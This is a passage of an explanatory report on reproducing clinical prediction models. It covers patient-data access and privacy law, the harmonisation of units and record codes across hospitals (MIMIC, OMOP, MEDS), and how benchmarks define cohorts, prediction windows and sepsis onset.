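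In their second test, Stibbe and colleagues added a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record. Nothing medical predicts a random label, so a model that recovers it must have memorised something about that patient. The AUROC for recovering the label was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500, or chance, for other patients. When they deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, the AUROC reached 1.000, which confirms that the test can detect strong memorisation.

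These results are fairly reassuring for a modest model (about 50 million parameters) trained on a very large hospital population. A team that trains a bigger model for too long on a small rare-disease cohort is closer to the 1,000-patient case and should probably run a similar test before publishing the model.

### Five forms of access

Curators can also limit who sees the records, and where.

| Form of access | How it works | What an outsider can re-check | What an outsider can't re-check |
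|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone takes a copy | Every step from the released file to the score | The curators' work before release |
| Credentialed access | Users take training, sign an agreement, then download | The same, once approved | The same; people who don't qualify can check nothing |
| Secure workspace | Users analyse the data on the host's computers, and only vetted results leave | The full analysis, while the host keeps the data, the software and the user's permission | Anything that needs the records combined with data the host won't admit |
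| Code sent to the data | The host runs an outsider's program and returns the results | Whether the program earns the reported score | Whether the labels are right, and which patients the program gets wrong |
| Synthetic data | Users receive artificial records that imitate real ones | Whether the code runs | The score on real patients |

Credentialed access depends on users keeping their promises. The licence for the 2026 sleep data requires users to complete training in research ethics and HIPAA and to publish their code. When a contestant asked which certificate he needed, the organisers replied that it was up to him to interpret the requirement, and that they did not want missing paperwork to be a barrier (PhysioNet Challenge (2026), in *Announcing the 2026 PhysioNet Challenge*). This leniency makes it easier for outsiders to check results, but it weakens one of the few safeguards of credentialed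 access.

Online language models have made it easy to break such an agreement by accident. In April 2023, PhysioNet told users that its credentialed agreement forbids sharing data with third parties, including by pasting records into ChatGPT or sending them through OpenAI's API. It directed people who wanted to use these models to cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure, with human review of prompts turned off. Users can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, so that no records go to a third party. This also helps reproducibility, because if a company withdraws an online model, nobody can rerun the analysis.

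The EHR DREAM Challenge showed that outsiders can develop prediction models without seeing any patient records. Entrants had to predict death within 180 days of a hospital visit, using electronic health records (EHR) from the University of Washington's health system. In a pilot, a developer who never saw the data raised the AUROC from 0.69, with a model that used only demographic data, to 0.92, with one that used the thousand most common diagnoses, procedures and drugs. For the contest itself, entrants packed their program into a container with all the software it needed. The organisers tested each container on synthetic records to catch errors, then trained and scored it on real ones inside the university's secure system.

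Bergquist and colleagues, who ran the contest, reported the results in *Evaluation of crowdsourced mortality prediction models as a framework for assessing artificial intelligence in medicine* (2024). Twenty-five teams trained models on more than 1.1 million patients, and the organisers tested them on patients from the following year. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.947. The organisers also found that models trained on identical data differed in accuracy between racial groups and between men and women. The teams could not have discovered this by themselves. Anyone who doubts the reported AUROC can ask the university to run the container again, but has to trust the university's records of who died and when.

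Several hospitals can take part in the same way if they store their records in a common format, such as the Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS). Its lead developer, Matthew McDermott, argues in Columbia DBMI's *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework to Accelerate Health AI Research* that pooling patient data instead "opens a lot more risk" of accidental leaks. Some risk remains even when each hospital keeps its own data. Pernet and colleagues note that when hospitals exchange the parameters of locally trained models, someone still has to check what those parameters reveal.

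Synthetic data are artificial records generated by a model trained on real ones. They are useful for writing and debugging code, as in the DREAM contest, but a poor basis for checking a result. The MIMIC-IV model that Tonekaboni and colleagues tested produced rare codes less often than they occur in real patients. A generator that does this would underrepresent the unusual events that prediction models are supposed to catch. Synthetic data don't guarantee privacy either, because a generator can memorise real records. Developers usually test for this by measuring how close each artificial record is to its nearest real one, or by attacking the generator to learn who was in the training data.

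### The law in late 2026

Once a hospital has properly de-identified records, HIPAA's Privacy Rule no longer restricts them, although HHS accepts that a small risk of identification remains. The rule does not require recipients to sign anything, so an American repository that asks for a signature on de-identified data is going beyond what the rule requires.

European law is stricter and, for now, less settled. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. If a hospital replaces names with codes but keeps the key, the records are only pseudonymised and remain personal data for that hospital. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that pseudonymised records can be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone.

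The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applies this ruling to research in EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). If a hospital sends coded excerpts to an independent institute that sets its own research aims, the institute's own means of identifying patients decide whether the data are personal for it. Three of the board's other points make wide sharing harder:

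- A promise in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition, so a signed agreement not to re-identify patients can't make records anonymous by itself.
- If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the records to someone who could identify the patients, the records are personal for the recipient too.
- A data set is anonymous only if the protection works for every person in it. One recognisable patient brings the whole file under the GDPR, unless the holder handles the anonymous part separately.

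The guidelines are a draft, and the board took comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). EU lawmakers are also revising the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

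The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will create a common process for accessing hospital records. From March 2029, researchers will be able to apply to a national access body for most kinds of health data, with genomic and some other data following in 2031. Successful applicants will work in a secure workspace and may take out only non-personal results. Patients can opt out. The access body will delete the prepared data within six months after a permit ends, but it can keep the instructions for recreating them. Anyone who repeats a study later will need a new permit, and may get a slightly different cohort because some patients have opted out since.

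The United States also limits data transfers abroad. The Justice Department rule that led PhysioNet to block users in China and several other countries took effect in April 2025. It restricts those countries' access to health data on more than 10,000 Americans. The rule treats even de-identified records, such as those in MIMIC-IV, as a security risk, although HIPAA does not restrict them. Researchers in these countries lose access to the collections with the most safeguards but can still use those with the fewest, because the rule exempts data that anyone can already download from an open repository.

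### The cost of sharing too little

Some researchers argue that caution about sharing data also harms patients. In *Global healthcare fairness* (2022), Seastedt and colleagues reviewed the evidence on re-identification from public health data sets and concluded that slowing medical research would do more harm than imperfect anonymisation does. They argued that poorer countries would suffer most, because higher barriers would keep their patients out of the data developers use to build and test models. One of them, Leo Celi, helps to run MIMIC, so he has an interest in the answer. Pernet and colleagues add a financial argument. One analysis of a brain-imaging initiative counted 913 publications that used its shared data, and estimated that collecting those data again would have cost between $0.89 billion and $1.71 billion. It would also have required new scans of many volunteers.

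One objection to open release is that patients may not have agreed to it. An ethics board waived the consent requirement for the 2026 sleep data, so nobody asked the patients. Curators also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and the EDPB warns that identification typically becomes easier as techniques improve and more outside information appears. Patients can't change their heartbeat as they would a stolen password. The shortage of known victims is only modest reassurance, since someone who identified a patient for gain would have little reason to announce it.

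On the evidence so far, sharing seems better for most patients. Successful attacks needed a named sample of the patient's own signals, a small pool of candidates or a large part of the patient's record, and few people who could do harm have any of these. The case for sharing is weaker for the very old and people with rare conditions, who are easier to recognise. Curators could leave these patients out, and the EDPB's every-person test gives European curators a reason to do so. But then nobody could use the collection to check whether a model works for these patients.

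## Making records from different devices and hospitals comparable

A researcher who has permission to use two collections usually still can't run one program on both. The hospitals may use different units for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Their monitors may sample at different rates, and their databases may use different codes for heart rate. Harmonisation means converting such records to common variables, units, time steps and formats. If two teams convert the same records differently, they train on different data, so their scores can differ even when they use the same algorithm.

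### What differs, and how it misleads a model

| Difference | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate | One laboratory records at 200 Hz, another at 512 Hz | A program that counts samples instead of seconds takes a 10 Hz wave for a 4 Hz one |
| Filters | One device removes everything below 1 Hz, another keeps it | The slow waves of deep sleep look weaker on the first device |
| Resolution | A coarse recorder stores voltage in steps of 2 µV | Waves smaller than a step disappear |
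| Electrode placement | One laboratory measures voltage against the opposite ear, another against a neighbouring electrode | The same brain activity has a different size and shape |
| Missing channels | A recording has no chin-muscle signal | A program that fills the gap with zeros finds the slack muscles typical of dreaming sleep |
| Units | Temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius | A normal 98.6 looks like an impossible fever |
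| Item codes | Heart rate is item 211 or item 220045 | The model behaves as if nobody had measured heart rate |
| How often staff measure | Blood pressure every five minutes or every hour | Frequent readings catch more brief falls, so the patients look sicker |

The 2026 sleep recordings have most of the waveform problems in this table. PhysioNet warns that channels, filter settings, resolution and noise differ between sites, between patients, and even between signals in one recording. Sampling rates also vary within sites, so contestants' programs have to check each file instead of applying one conversion rule per hospital. To save space, the organisers kept only a fixed list of channels. They otherwise left the recordings as the hospitals made them, because they want models that can handle these differences.

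Analysts can undo some of these differences. If a laboratory recorded electrodes C3 and F3 against the same ear, subtracting one channel from the other gives the voltage between C3 and F3, because the ear's contribution cancels. But if the laboratory stored only the result of that subtraction, analysts can't recover the two original channels.

Equipment differences do the most harm when they correlate with the outcome being predicted. Suppose one hospital has a large memory clinic and noisy old amplifiers, while another has no memory clinic and new equipment. A model trained on records from both could predict cognitive impairment from the noise. It would do well on unseen patients from those two hospitals but fail at a third.

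### Two conversions worked through

American hospitals usually report creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and European ones in micromoles per litre. A mole of creatinine weighs about 113.1 grams, so

$$1.2\ \text{mg/dL} = 12\ \text{mg/L} = \frac{12}{113.1}\ \text{mmol/L} \approx 106\ \mu\text{mol/L}$$

In the original SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, a creatinine of 5 mg/dL (442 µmol/L) or more gets the maximum four points for the kidneys. A program that reads 106 µmol/L as 106 mg/dL gives those four points to someone whose kidneys may be fine. The opposite mistake misses real kidney failure, because values in mg/dL never reach a threshold of 442. Many studies also use SOFA to decide who had sepsis, so unit errors can affect the labels as well as the inputs.

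This mistake is easy to catch, since nobody has a creatinine of 106 mg/dL. It is harder to catch for magnesium. A normal magnesium of 0.85 mmol/L is about 2.1 mg/dL, but 0.85 mg/dL is also possible and indicates a severe deficiency, so a check for impossible values would miss the error.

Unit labels can also be wrong. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that converts hospital records and links each converted value to its source. In one set of records from the University of Colorado, a temperature column was labelled Celsius, but Yang, Wang and colleagues concluded from the range of values that it was in Fahrenheit. In MIMIC-IV, their unit check flagged twelve laboratory codes that seemed to mix incompatible units, but on inspection these were different ways of writing the same quantity. The computer could flag both cases, but a person had to decide that only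 the temperatures needed converting.

Waveforms recorded at different rates can be resampled to a common rate, but a signal sampled $f$ times a second can only represent frequencies below $f/2$. If a team resamples every recording to 64 Hz, perhaps to match its slowest device, it loses everything above 32 Hz. This does little harm to sleep staging, which relies mostly on slower waves, but it removes all of the 40–140 Hz activity that Alvarado-Rojas and colleagues tested as a warning of seizures. Resampling back to 256 Hz doesn't restore that activity.

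A careless conversion can also create activity that was never there. Suppose the analyst reduces a 256 Hz recording to 64 Hz by keeping every fourth sample, and the recording contains 60 Hz interference from the American mains supply. At the $k$-th sample kept, the interference is

$$\cos\left(2\pi \cdot 60 \cdot \tfrac{k}{64}\right) = \cos\left(2\pi k - 2\pi \cdot 4 \cdot \tfrac{k}{64}\right) = \cos\left(2\pi \cdot 4 \cdot \tfrac{k}{64}\right)$$

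Sampling 60 Hz mains hum at 64 Hz produces the same values as sampling a 4 Hz wave, so the hum looks like slow brain activity. To prevent this, the analyst has to filter out high frequencies before dropping samples. Readers can't reproduce the signal if the only description in a paper is "we resampled to 64 Hz".

### One hospital, two record systems

In 2008, the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC replaced its ICU record system, Philips CareVue, with one called MetaVision. The new system gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) used this change to study how switching record systems within the same hospital affects a prediction model.

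One study used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 ICU stays in MIMIC-III to predict whether the patient would die in the ICU. MIMIC-III hides the true year of each stay from ordinary users, so the researchers obtained it under a special agreement. For each year from 2003, they retrained the models on all earlier years and tested them on that year's patients. They used two versions of the data. One kept 181 measurements under their original codes. For the other, experts sorted these measurements by hand into 68 clinical categories and converted the units, for example combining items 211 and 220045 as heart rate.

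| Model | Average AUROC, original codes | Average AUROC, grouped | Largest drop, original codes | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The last two models are neural networks that read measurements in time order, and GRU-D also accounts for gaps. The "largest drop" is measured from the first test year to the worst later one.

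With the original codes, performance fell sharply in 2008. The models had learned to use item 211, which was now empty, and had not been trained on item 220045. Most did not recover quickly even when later retrained with the new codes, although GRU-D began to recover after about two years. Patients and treatments also changed over the decade, so the software can't explain every drop. But grouping the codes removed most of the loss for three of the four models without changing the patients or their treatment, which is strong evidence that the codes were the main problem.

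Automatic methods worked less well than the experts' grouping. Nestor and colleagues tried grouping the codes by their text descriptions, which helped some models but not the random forest or the LSTM. A standard statistical method for compressing many variables into a few did worse than using the original codes. However, the expert grouping applies only to MIMIC, so another hospital's experts would have to make their own.

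Tests on MIMIC usually shuffle all the years together, which would have hidden much of this. When Nestor and colleagues tested the random forest that way, it scored 0.82 with the original codes, compared with 0.76 when they tested it on each new year. The gap was only about 0.02 with grouped codes. Anyone with MIMIC-III can still run a rough version of the before-and-after test without the true dates, because the item codes identify which system recorded a stay.

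### What the common formats are for

Researchers don't have to invent a new arrangement for every pair of hospitals. Several standards exist, but they solve different parts of the problem.

| Standard | Main use | What it makes uniform |
|---|---|---|
| OMOP | Studies across many hospitals' databases | Tables and medical vocabulary |
| FHIR | Exchanging records with live hospital software | The form in which programs request and receive data |
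| ricu | Loading open ICU collections in the R programming language | Variable definitions, units and time steps |
| EDF | Storing brain, heart and sleep recordings | The signal file |
| BIDS | Organising brain recordings and scans | Folders, file names and descriptions |
| MEDS | Training prediction models on hospital records | A timeline of events |

OMOP, the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership's common data model, specifies which table each fact belongs in and maps local codes to standard ones. It is the most thorough of these standards for ordinary records, but it also requires the most work. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) matters more once a hospital uses a prediction model. SMART Health IT's *Comments on FDA Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) discuss it as an interface through which a device reads a patient's record.

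The ricu package covers several open ICU collections, including MIMIC, eICU, HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb. For each variable, such as heart rate, its concept library lists the codes each collection uses, the expected unit and the plausible range. A user who asks for heart rate gets items 211 and 220045 together. The library stores the kind of expert grouping that Nestor and colleagues had to make by hand, and anyone can read it and object to a choice.

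An EDF (European Data Format) file begins with a header that gives each channel's name, unit, sampling rate and filter settings. The 2026 sleep recordings are EDF files, so a program can detect how they differ. But hospitals can fill in the header carelessly or use different names for the same channel. BIDS (Brain Imaging Data Structure) adds fixed folder names and separate description files, so that a program can find every patient's recording and see which channels are bad. Neither standard changes the signal, so recordings that follow both can still have different sampling rates and electrode positions.

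Hospital records and waveforms are still mostly stored in separate formats. The current OMOP version, 5.4, has no dedicated place for waveforms (Houghtaling, Talapova and colleagues, 2025, *OMOP Waveform Extension*). Houghtaling and colleagues propose adding four tables, for recording sessions, signal files, channel details such as sampling rate and units, and values computed from the signal. The samples would stay in outside files because they would overwhelm the database. In a trial with data from three sites, recordings with up to about eight channels fit the new tables, but existing OMOP tools can't use these tables yet. The proposal has no new table for labels on moments within a signal, such as an abnormal heart rhythm, which Houghtaling and colleagues think existing tables can hold.

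### MEDS, the minimal format

Arnrich, Choi and colleagues, in *Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS)*, introduced MEDS at a 2024 workshop as a minimal alternative. According to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Health AI Has a Standards Problem. Researchers Want to Fix It*, OMOP has 400 fields in 40 tables, while MEDS requires three fields: who the patient is, when something happened, and what it was. MEDS's *Medical Event Data Standard* adds two optional columns, for a number and for text. Here is an invented patient, with codes that imitate those in the MIMIC-IV conversion:

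| subject_id | time | code | numeric_value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70551 | (none) | GENDER//F | |
| 70551 | 2101-01-01 00:00 | MEDS_BIRTH | |
| 70551 | 2168-03-04 09:12 | ADMISSION//EMERGENCY | |
| 70551 | 2168-03-04 10:05 | VITAL//220045//bpm | 62 |
| 70551 | 2168-03-04 10:40 | VITAL//220045//bpm | 148 |
| 70551 | 2168-03-04 11:30 | LAB//50912//mg/dL | 1.2 |
| 70551 | 2168-03-09 00:00 | MEDS_DEATH | |

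According to the MEDS conversion guide, a patient's rows for sex, birth and death all come from a single row of MIMIC's patient table. The converter calculates the birth date by subtracting the patient's age from a year, so only the year of birth is meaningful. Anyone can see real rows by downloading the 100-patient sample, *MIMIC-IV demo data in the Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS)* (van de Water, Steinberg and colleagues, 2025), which is already split into fixed sets of 80 training, 10 tuning and 10 test patients.

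MEDS fixes only two codes for general use, birth and death, so other codes can differ between hospitals. The code in the creatinine row, for example, contains MIMIC's own item number and the unit. A hospital that reports creatinine in micromoles per litre would have a different code, so nobody would mistake 1.2 and 106 for values in the same unit, but a model trained on MIMIC would treat the other hospital's creatinine as an unknown code. The meaning of "subject" can also vary. In eICU it may mean one hospital admission instead of one person, so a team that splits eICU by subject could put the same person in both the training and the test data.

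Its designers accept this because they want to move the training code between hospitals, and MIT Jameel Clinic reports that they expect each hospital to train its own model on its own records. McDermott, in *MEDS & OHDSI*, likewise describes the main use as prediction "within a single dataset". MEDS therefore makes replication much easier, since another hospital can repeat the same training procedure without rewriting the code, but it helps much less with moving a trained model from one hospital to another.

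OMOP and MEDS can also be used together. McDermott lists ready-made converters to MEDS from OMOP and FHIR, and from MIMIC-IV, eICU, HiRID and four other collections. He says in Columbia DBMI's *The Universal Adapter* that many MEDS users start from OMOP data. These users can keep OMOP's standard vocabulary and still use the programs written for MEDS.

By May 2026, 21 institutions in 12 countries had adopted MEDS, and it had supported 27 papers and preprints and 17 datasets or dataset formats, according to Columbia DBMI. In August 2025, McDermott, Xu and colleagues had counted just over 15 institutions in eight countries (*MEDS*, 2025). Projects that used it reportedly needed 33% to 70% fewer lines of code. These figures come from its developers and measure popularity and convenience, not whether more results have held up when someone repeated the work.

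According to the MEDS website, official support for waveforms is still in progress, and existing tools do not yet convert units or vocabularies out of the box. The developers also want better checks for impossible or mislabelled values, and they leave it to each dataset's creator to use meaningful version numbers. The lack of waveform support rules out most uses for seizure researchers, and ICU researchers still face the creatinine problem because the tools do not convert units.

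MEDS-DEV, the project's shared benchmark, compares methods across many datasets rather than on a single test set. Contributors supply datasets in MEDS format, prediction tasks that mean the same thing in each dataset, and code for training models. A hospital can then train any of these models from scratch on its own patients' records and report the score without releasing the records. If enough hospitals did this, researchers could see whether one method performs best at all of them or only at some. Outsiders could not check a score computed from private records, but they could repeat the method on records of their own.

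MEDS's *benchmark* page ranks models on a leaderboard, with a warning that the results, "while in principle reproducible, are not yet finalized". So there is no good evidence yet about which methods perform best on MEDS-DEV.

### What conversion throws away

Yang and colleagues compared published OMOP and MEDS versions of the same 100 patients from MIMIC-IV.

| | OMOP version | MEDS version |
|---|---|---|
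| Rows | 423,057 | 916,166 |
| Rows linked to a standard concept | 98.3% | 13.5% |
| Link to the source row | None | A row key for 95.2% of events, without the table's name |
| When a result became available | Not kept | Not kept |
| Whether staff ordered, dispensed or gave a drug | One type for all drug rows | Recoverable for 99.8% of drug events |

The OMOP version is much easier to compare with another hospital's data, but the MEDS version stays closer to the original records. Staff may order a drug and never give it, so a model trained on the OMOP version could learn from treatments patients never received.

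Codes also do not translate one-to-one. *FoMoH* (2025), a comparison of models for hospital records, notes that several local codes can match one standard code, and one local code can match several standard codes. It therefore ran two of its models on OMOP data and several others on MEDS data, using the format each was designed for. This treats each model fairly, but a difference in score may come partly from the format.

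Losing the times can do even more damage. MIMIC-IV lists the diagnoses for an admission without recording when doctors made each one, and a careless conversion might date them all to the moment of arrival. Yang and colleagues tried this with 131,007 patients, training a model to predict from the first six hours whether a patient would die by the day after discharge. The misdated diagnoses inflated its AUROC to 0.965. Given only the information available at six hours, the same model scored 0.642, worse than the 0.829 of a model trained on properly timed data.

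Automatic format checks can miss such errors. Yang and colleagues planted 28 faults in converted data, nine of which reached the OMOP database. The standard OMOP quality checker found five of those nine. The researchers' own checks found all 28, but the researchers had also chosen the faults, so this result is weaker evidence of how well the checks would catch unplanned errors.

Converting records to common time steps also discards information. Nestor and colleagues averaged all readings within an hour, as many ICU studies do. The invented patient's heart rates of 62 and 148 would become 105, a rate nobody recorded. They kept track of whether a value was measured in that hour and the time since the last reading, but not the number of readings. That number can matter, because a nurse who takes six readings in an hour may be worried about the patient. Their grouping also combined glucose readings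 from finger pricks with those from laboratory blood samples, although finger pricks are less reliable in patients with poor circulation.

Some researchers therefore prefer to train on records in their original, uneven form. The number of readings and the choice of test contain information, and a model trained on varied enough records might learn to handle the unevenness. But this information partly reflects local habits. For example, one hospital might order lactate tests only when doctors suspect sepsis, while another orders them for every patient.

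Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?*, had a language model read 48 hours of raw ICU measurements, in their original units, and write a short summary like the notes doctors give each other at a change of shift. A second model turned the summary into a fixed-length list of numbers for prediction. Models trained this way on MIMIC-IV or HiRID predicted deaths in a third hospital system with an AUROC of 0.72. Models trained on hourly averages got 0.50, the same as guessing.

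That comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of raw records. Three methods of filling gaps in the hourly data all scored 0.50 from both source collections, which looks more like a complete failure than a gradual loss of information. ICU clinicians helped match the variables across the collections, but MIMIC-IV still had 60 and the third system had 75. Ji and colleagues also rescaled the hourly values separately within each collection, while the summaries kept the original units. The summaries also lost accuracy when transferred to the third system, since the same method reached 0.89 when trained there. The summarising model is part of the conversion, so anyone reproducing the result needs the same version and the same instructions.

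For now, the safest practice is to publish the original values and the conversion code alongside the converted values. When Yang and colleagues convert units, they keep the source value next to the normalised one. Other teams can then undo a bad conversion or try a different one, which they can't do with only hourly averages.

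## Defining the patients, the prediction moment and the outcome

Even with well-converted records, each team has to decide which patients to include, when the model makes its prediction, how far back its input data can go, and which later events count as the outcome. A shared benchmark has to specify all of these choices.

### The parts of a prediction task

Peng and colleagues, who built the waveform benchmark Actionwave (November 2026), use a notation that fits most clinical forecasts. The model predicts at time $T$, using measurements from a period of length $W$ just before it. After a warning gap $G$ comes an outcome window of length $H$:

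$$\text{observation window} = [T-W,\ T) \qquad \text{outcome window} = [T+G,\ T+G+H)$$

A square bracket includes the endpoint and a round bracket excludes it. The gap gives staff time to act. If they need an hour to examine a patient and start antibiotics, a model that can predict only the next ten minutes doesn't give them enough time.

In an example sepsis task, $W$ = 6 hours, $G$ = 1 hour and $H$ = 5 hours, and an invented patient entered the ICU at 05:00. At 14:00, the model predicts whether sepsis will begin between 15:00 and 20:00. It can use anything known from 08:00 until just before 14:00.

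| Clock time | Entry in the record | Can the model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| 07:30 | Temperature 38.4 °C | No, it is too old |
| 08:00 | Heart rate 96 | Yes |
| 11:10 | Blood drawn for lactate, result at 11:55 | Yes |
| 13:20 | Blood drawn for creatinine, result at 14:25 | No, nobody knew the result at 14:00 |
| 13:59 | Blood pressure 92/50 | Yes |
| 14:00 | Heart rate 118 | No, the window has just closed |
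| Six days later | Billing code for sepsis | No |

The creatinine result is the easiest to get wrong. Yang and colleagues compared two converted versions of MIMIC-IV, and neither keeps result times, so a team using either one could not apply this rule exactly.

The label depends on when sepsis began, and sometimes there should be no label at all.

| Sepsis begins | Label for the 14:00 prediction |
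|---|---|
| 12:30 | None: exclude the patient, who already has sepsis |
| 14:20 | None: the event falls in the warning gap |
| 17:00 | Positive |
| 20:00 | Negative: the outcome window has just closed |
| Not by 16:00, when the patient leaves and the record stops | None: nobody knows what happened by 20:00 |

If the team kept patients like the one in the first row, the model could score well by detecting sepsis that doctors were already treating. The last row matters because counting every patient without a recorded event as healthy would teach the model that people who leave early never get sepsis. Peng and colleagues assign a negative label only when follow-up is long enough to establish that no event occurred.

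Many models repeat their prediction every hour. If a patient's sepsis begins at 17:00, the hourly predictions from 12:00 to 16:00 all count as positive examples, so that one patient contributes five. A benchmark with millions of examples may therefore contain only a few thousand patients who had the event.

### Working out when sepsis began

Hospital records don't contain a reliable entry for the moment sepsis started. For the 2019 competition, Reyna and colleagues computed it from three times:

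1. The time of suspected infection is when staff took blood cultures or gave intravenous antibiotics, whichever came first. If the antibiotics came first, the cultures had to follow within 24 hours. If the cultures came first, staff had to order antibiotics within 72 hours. In both cases the antibiotics had to continue for at least 72 hours.
2. The time of organ failure is when the patient's SOFA score rose by two points within 24 hours.
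3. Sepsis began at the earlier of these two times, provided that the organ failure came no more than 24 hours before the suspicion and no more than 12 hours after it.

In symbols, $t_{\text{sepsis}} = \min(t_{\text{suspicion}},\, t_{\text{SOFA}})$ if $-24 \le t_{\text{SOFA}} - t_{\text{suspicion}} \le 12$ hours. Otherwise the patient counts as not septic.

Other benchmarks define sepsis onset differently. *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (YAIB; Van de Water, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) always dates onset by the organ failure, which must occur between 48 hours before and 24 hours after infection is suspected.

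Suppose a patient enters the ICU on Monday morning. A nurse takes blood cultures at 10:00 on Wednesday, and antibiotics start at 13:00 and continue for five days, so the time of suspicion is 10:00. The SOFA score rises by two points at 18:00. The second row below shows this patient, and the other rows change only the time of the organ failure.

| SOFA score rises | Relative to suspicion | Onset, 2019 rule | Onset, YAIB rule |
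|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 07:00 | 3 hours before | Wednesday 07:00 | Wednesday 07:00 |
| **Wednesday 18:00** | **8 hours after** | **Wednesday 10:00** | **Wednesday 18:00** |
| Thursday 01:00 | 15 hours after | No sepsis | Thursday 01:00 |
| Tuesday 04:00 | 30 hours before | No sepsis | Tuesday 04:00 |

An alarm at 04:00 on Wednesday is six hours ahead of the first onset time for this patient, the lead that earned the most credit in the 2019 competition. The same alarm is 14 hours ahead of the second onset time, which the competition would have penalised slightly as too early.

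Read literally, the 2019 rule does not count a patient who dies after two days of antibiotics, because the treatment never reached 72 hours, although doctors would have wanted to catch that case. When the cultures come before the organ failure, the "onset" is the moment staff became suspicious enough to order a test. A model can then do well partly by predicting what doctors will do. A hospital that takes cultures early will also have earlier onsets than one that waits, even if their patients fall ill at the same time.

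Reyna and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis less than four hours after entering the ICU, and those with less than eight hours of data. This makes sense for a forecasting contest, since there is little to forecast for someone who arrives with sepsis, but it means the scores apply only to sepsis that develops later in the stay.

### Four tasks from one hospital

In *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (2017), Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues fixed one set of these choices for MIMIC-III and published the code, so anyone with access to the database could build the same tasks. They excluded patients under 18 and hospital admissions with more than one ICU stay or a transfer between units, which left 42,276 stays by 33,798 patients. They kept 17 physiological variables and set aside a fixed 15% of the patients for testing.

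| Task | When the model predicts | What it has to predict | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Once, after 48 hours | Whether the patient dies before leaving the hospital | 21,139 stays, 13.2% positive |
| Decompensation (rapid worsening) | Every hour from the fourth | Whether the patient dies in the next 24 hours | 3.43 million hours, 2.1% positive |
| Length of stay | Every hour from the fourth | How much longer the stay will last | 3.45 million hours |
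| Phenotyping | After the stay has ended | Which of 25 conditions the patient had | 41,902 stays |

The first task includes only half of the stays because the patient has to remain in the ICU for at least 48 hours. A patient who dies at 30 hours is therefore excluded. The number of examples in the second task can be misleading. Its 70,696 positive hours could come from as few as 3,000 deaths, because each death can supply only about 24 of them.

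Phenotyping identifies the conditions a patient had during a stay rather than forecasting them. As in MIMIC-IV, the diagnosis codes have no times attached, so Harutyunyan and colleagues could not tell when a patient first had a condition. Instead of guessing, they gave the model data from the whole stay. Their best model identified septicaemia with an AUROC of 0.85. Its input included the treatment and everything recorded afterwards, so the score does not show that it could give a respectable early warning of sepsis.

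Rewording the length-of-stay question can change how hard it looks. Models did poorly at placing the remaining stay in one of ten ranges, partly because a three-day stay looks much like a four-day one. Harutyunyan and colleagues then used the same model to predict, 24 hours after admission, whether a stay would exceed a week, and it reached an AUROC of 0.84. An earlier study reported 0.85 and 0.86 for a similar question, using larger private data sets and several models combined.

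Fixing the tasks let Harutyunyan and colleagues compare models properly. Neural networks that read the measurements in time order beat simpler linear models on every task. But most of the differences between models in predicting death in hospital were not statistically significant, which the researchers attributed to the small test set of 3,236 stays. By the time they published the full account, several other teams had used the code for one or more of the tasks.

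### The same tasks in several databases

In *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark from the Swiss HiRID collection, as Harutyunyan and colleagues had done from MIMIC-III. They complained that researchers still chose tasks and preprocessing ad hoc for each publication, and they defined the benchmark's tasks with clinicians.

YAIB builds on ricu's shared variable definitions and works with MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV, eICU, HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb. Its five built-in tasks are predicting death, acute kidney injury, sepsis, kidney function and length of stay. A researcher can change one choice, such as an exclusion rule, and rerun everything else as before. Jagd and colleagues used YAIB's code to prepare three of these databases in the same way for their pretraining experiments.

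*Yet Another ICU Benchmark* tests how much cohort and outcome definitions matter. It changes the exclusion rules for the mortality task and retrains the models. It also applies three published definitions of sepsis to MIMIC-IV, which put the share of stays with sepsis at 3.7%, 5.6% and 16.7%. It concludes that the choice of database, cohort and preprocessing has a major effect on scores, often larger than the effect of the model type.

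Part of that effect is arithmetic. Rare outcomes are often scored with the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are correct as the model catches more of the cases. A model that guesses at random gets an AUPRC equal to the share of cases in the data. It would score 0.037 under the strictest of the three sepsis definitions and 0.167, more than four times as much, under the loosest.

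The conclusion fits the MIMIC-III experiment by Nestor and colleagues, in which grouping the item codes improved the weakest model's results more than switching to the best model would have. But it doesn't hold everywhere. Jagd and colleagues trained two neural networks from scratch to predict death, each on 9,000 stays from one database.

| Database | AUPRC, network that handles missing values directly | AUPRC, standard network with gaps filled by averages |
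|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| eICU | 0.32 | 0.15 |

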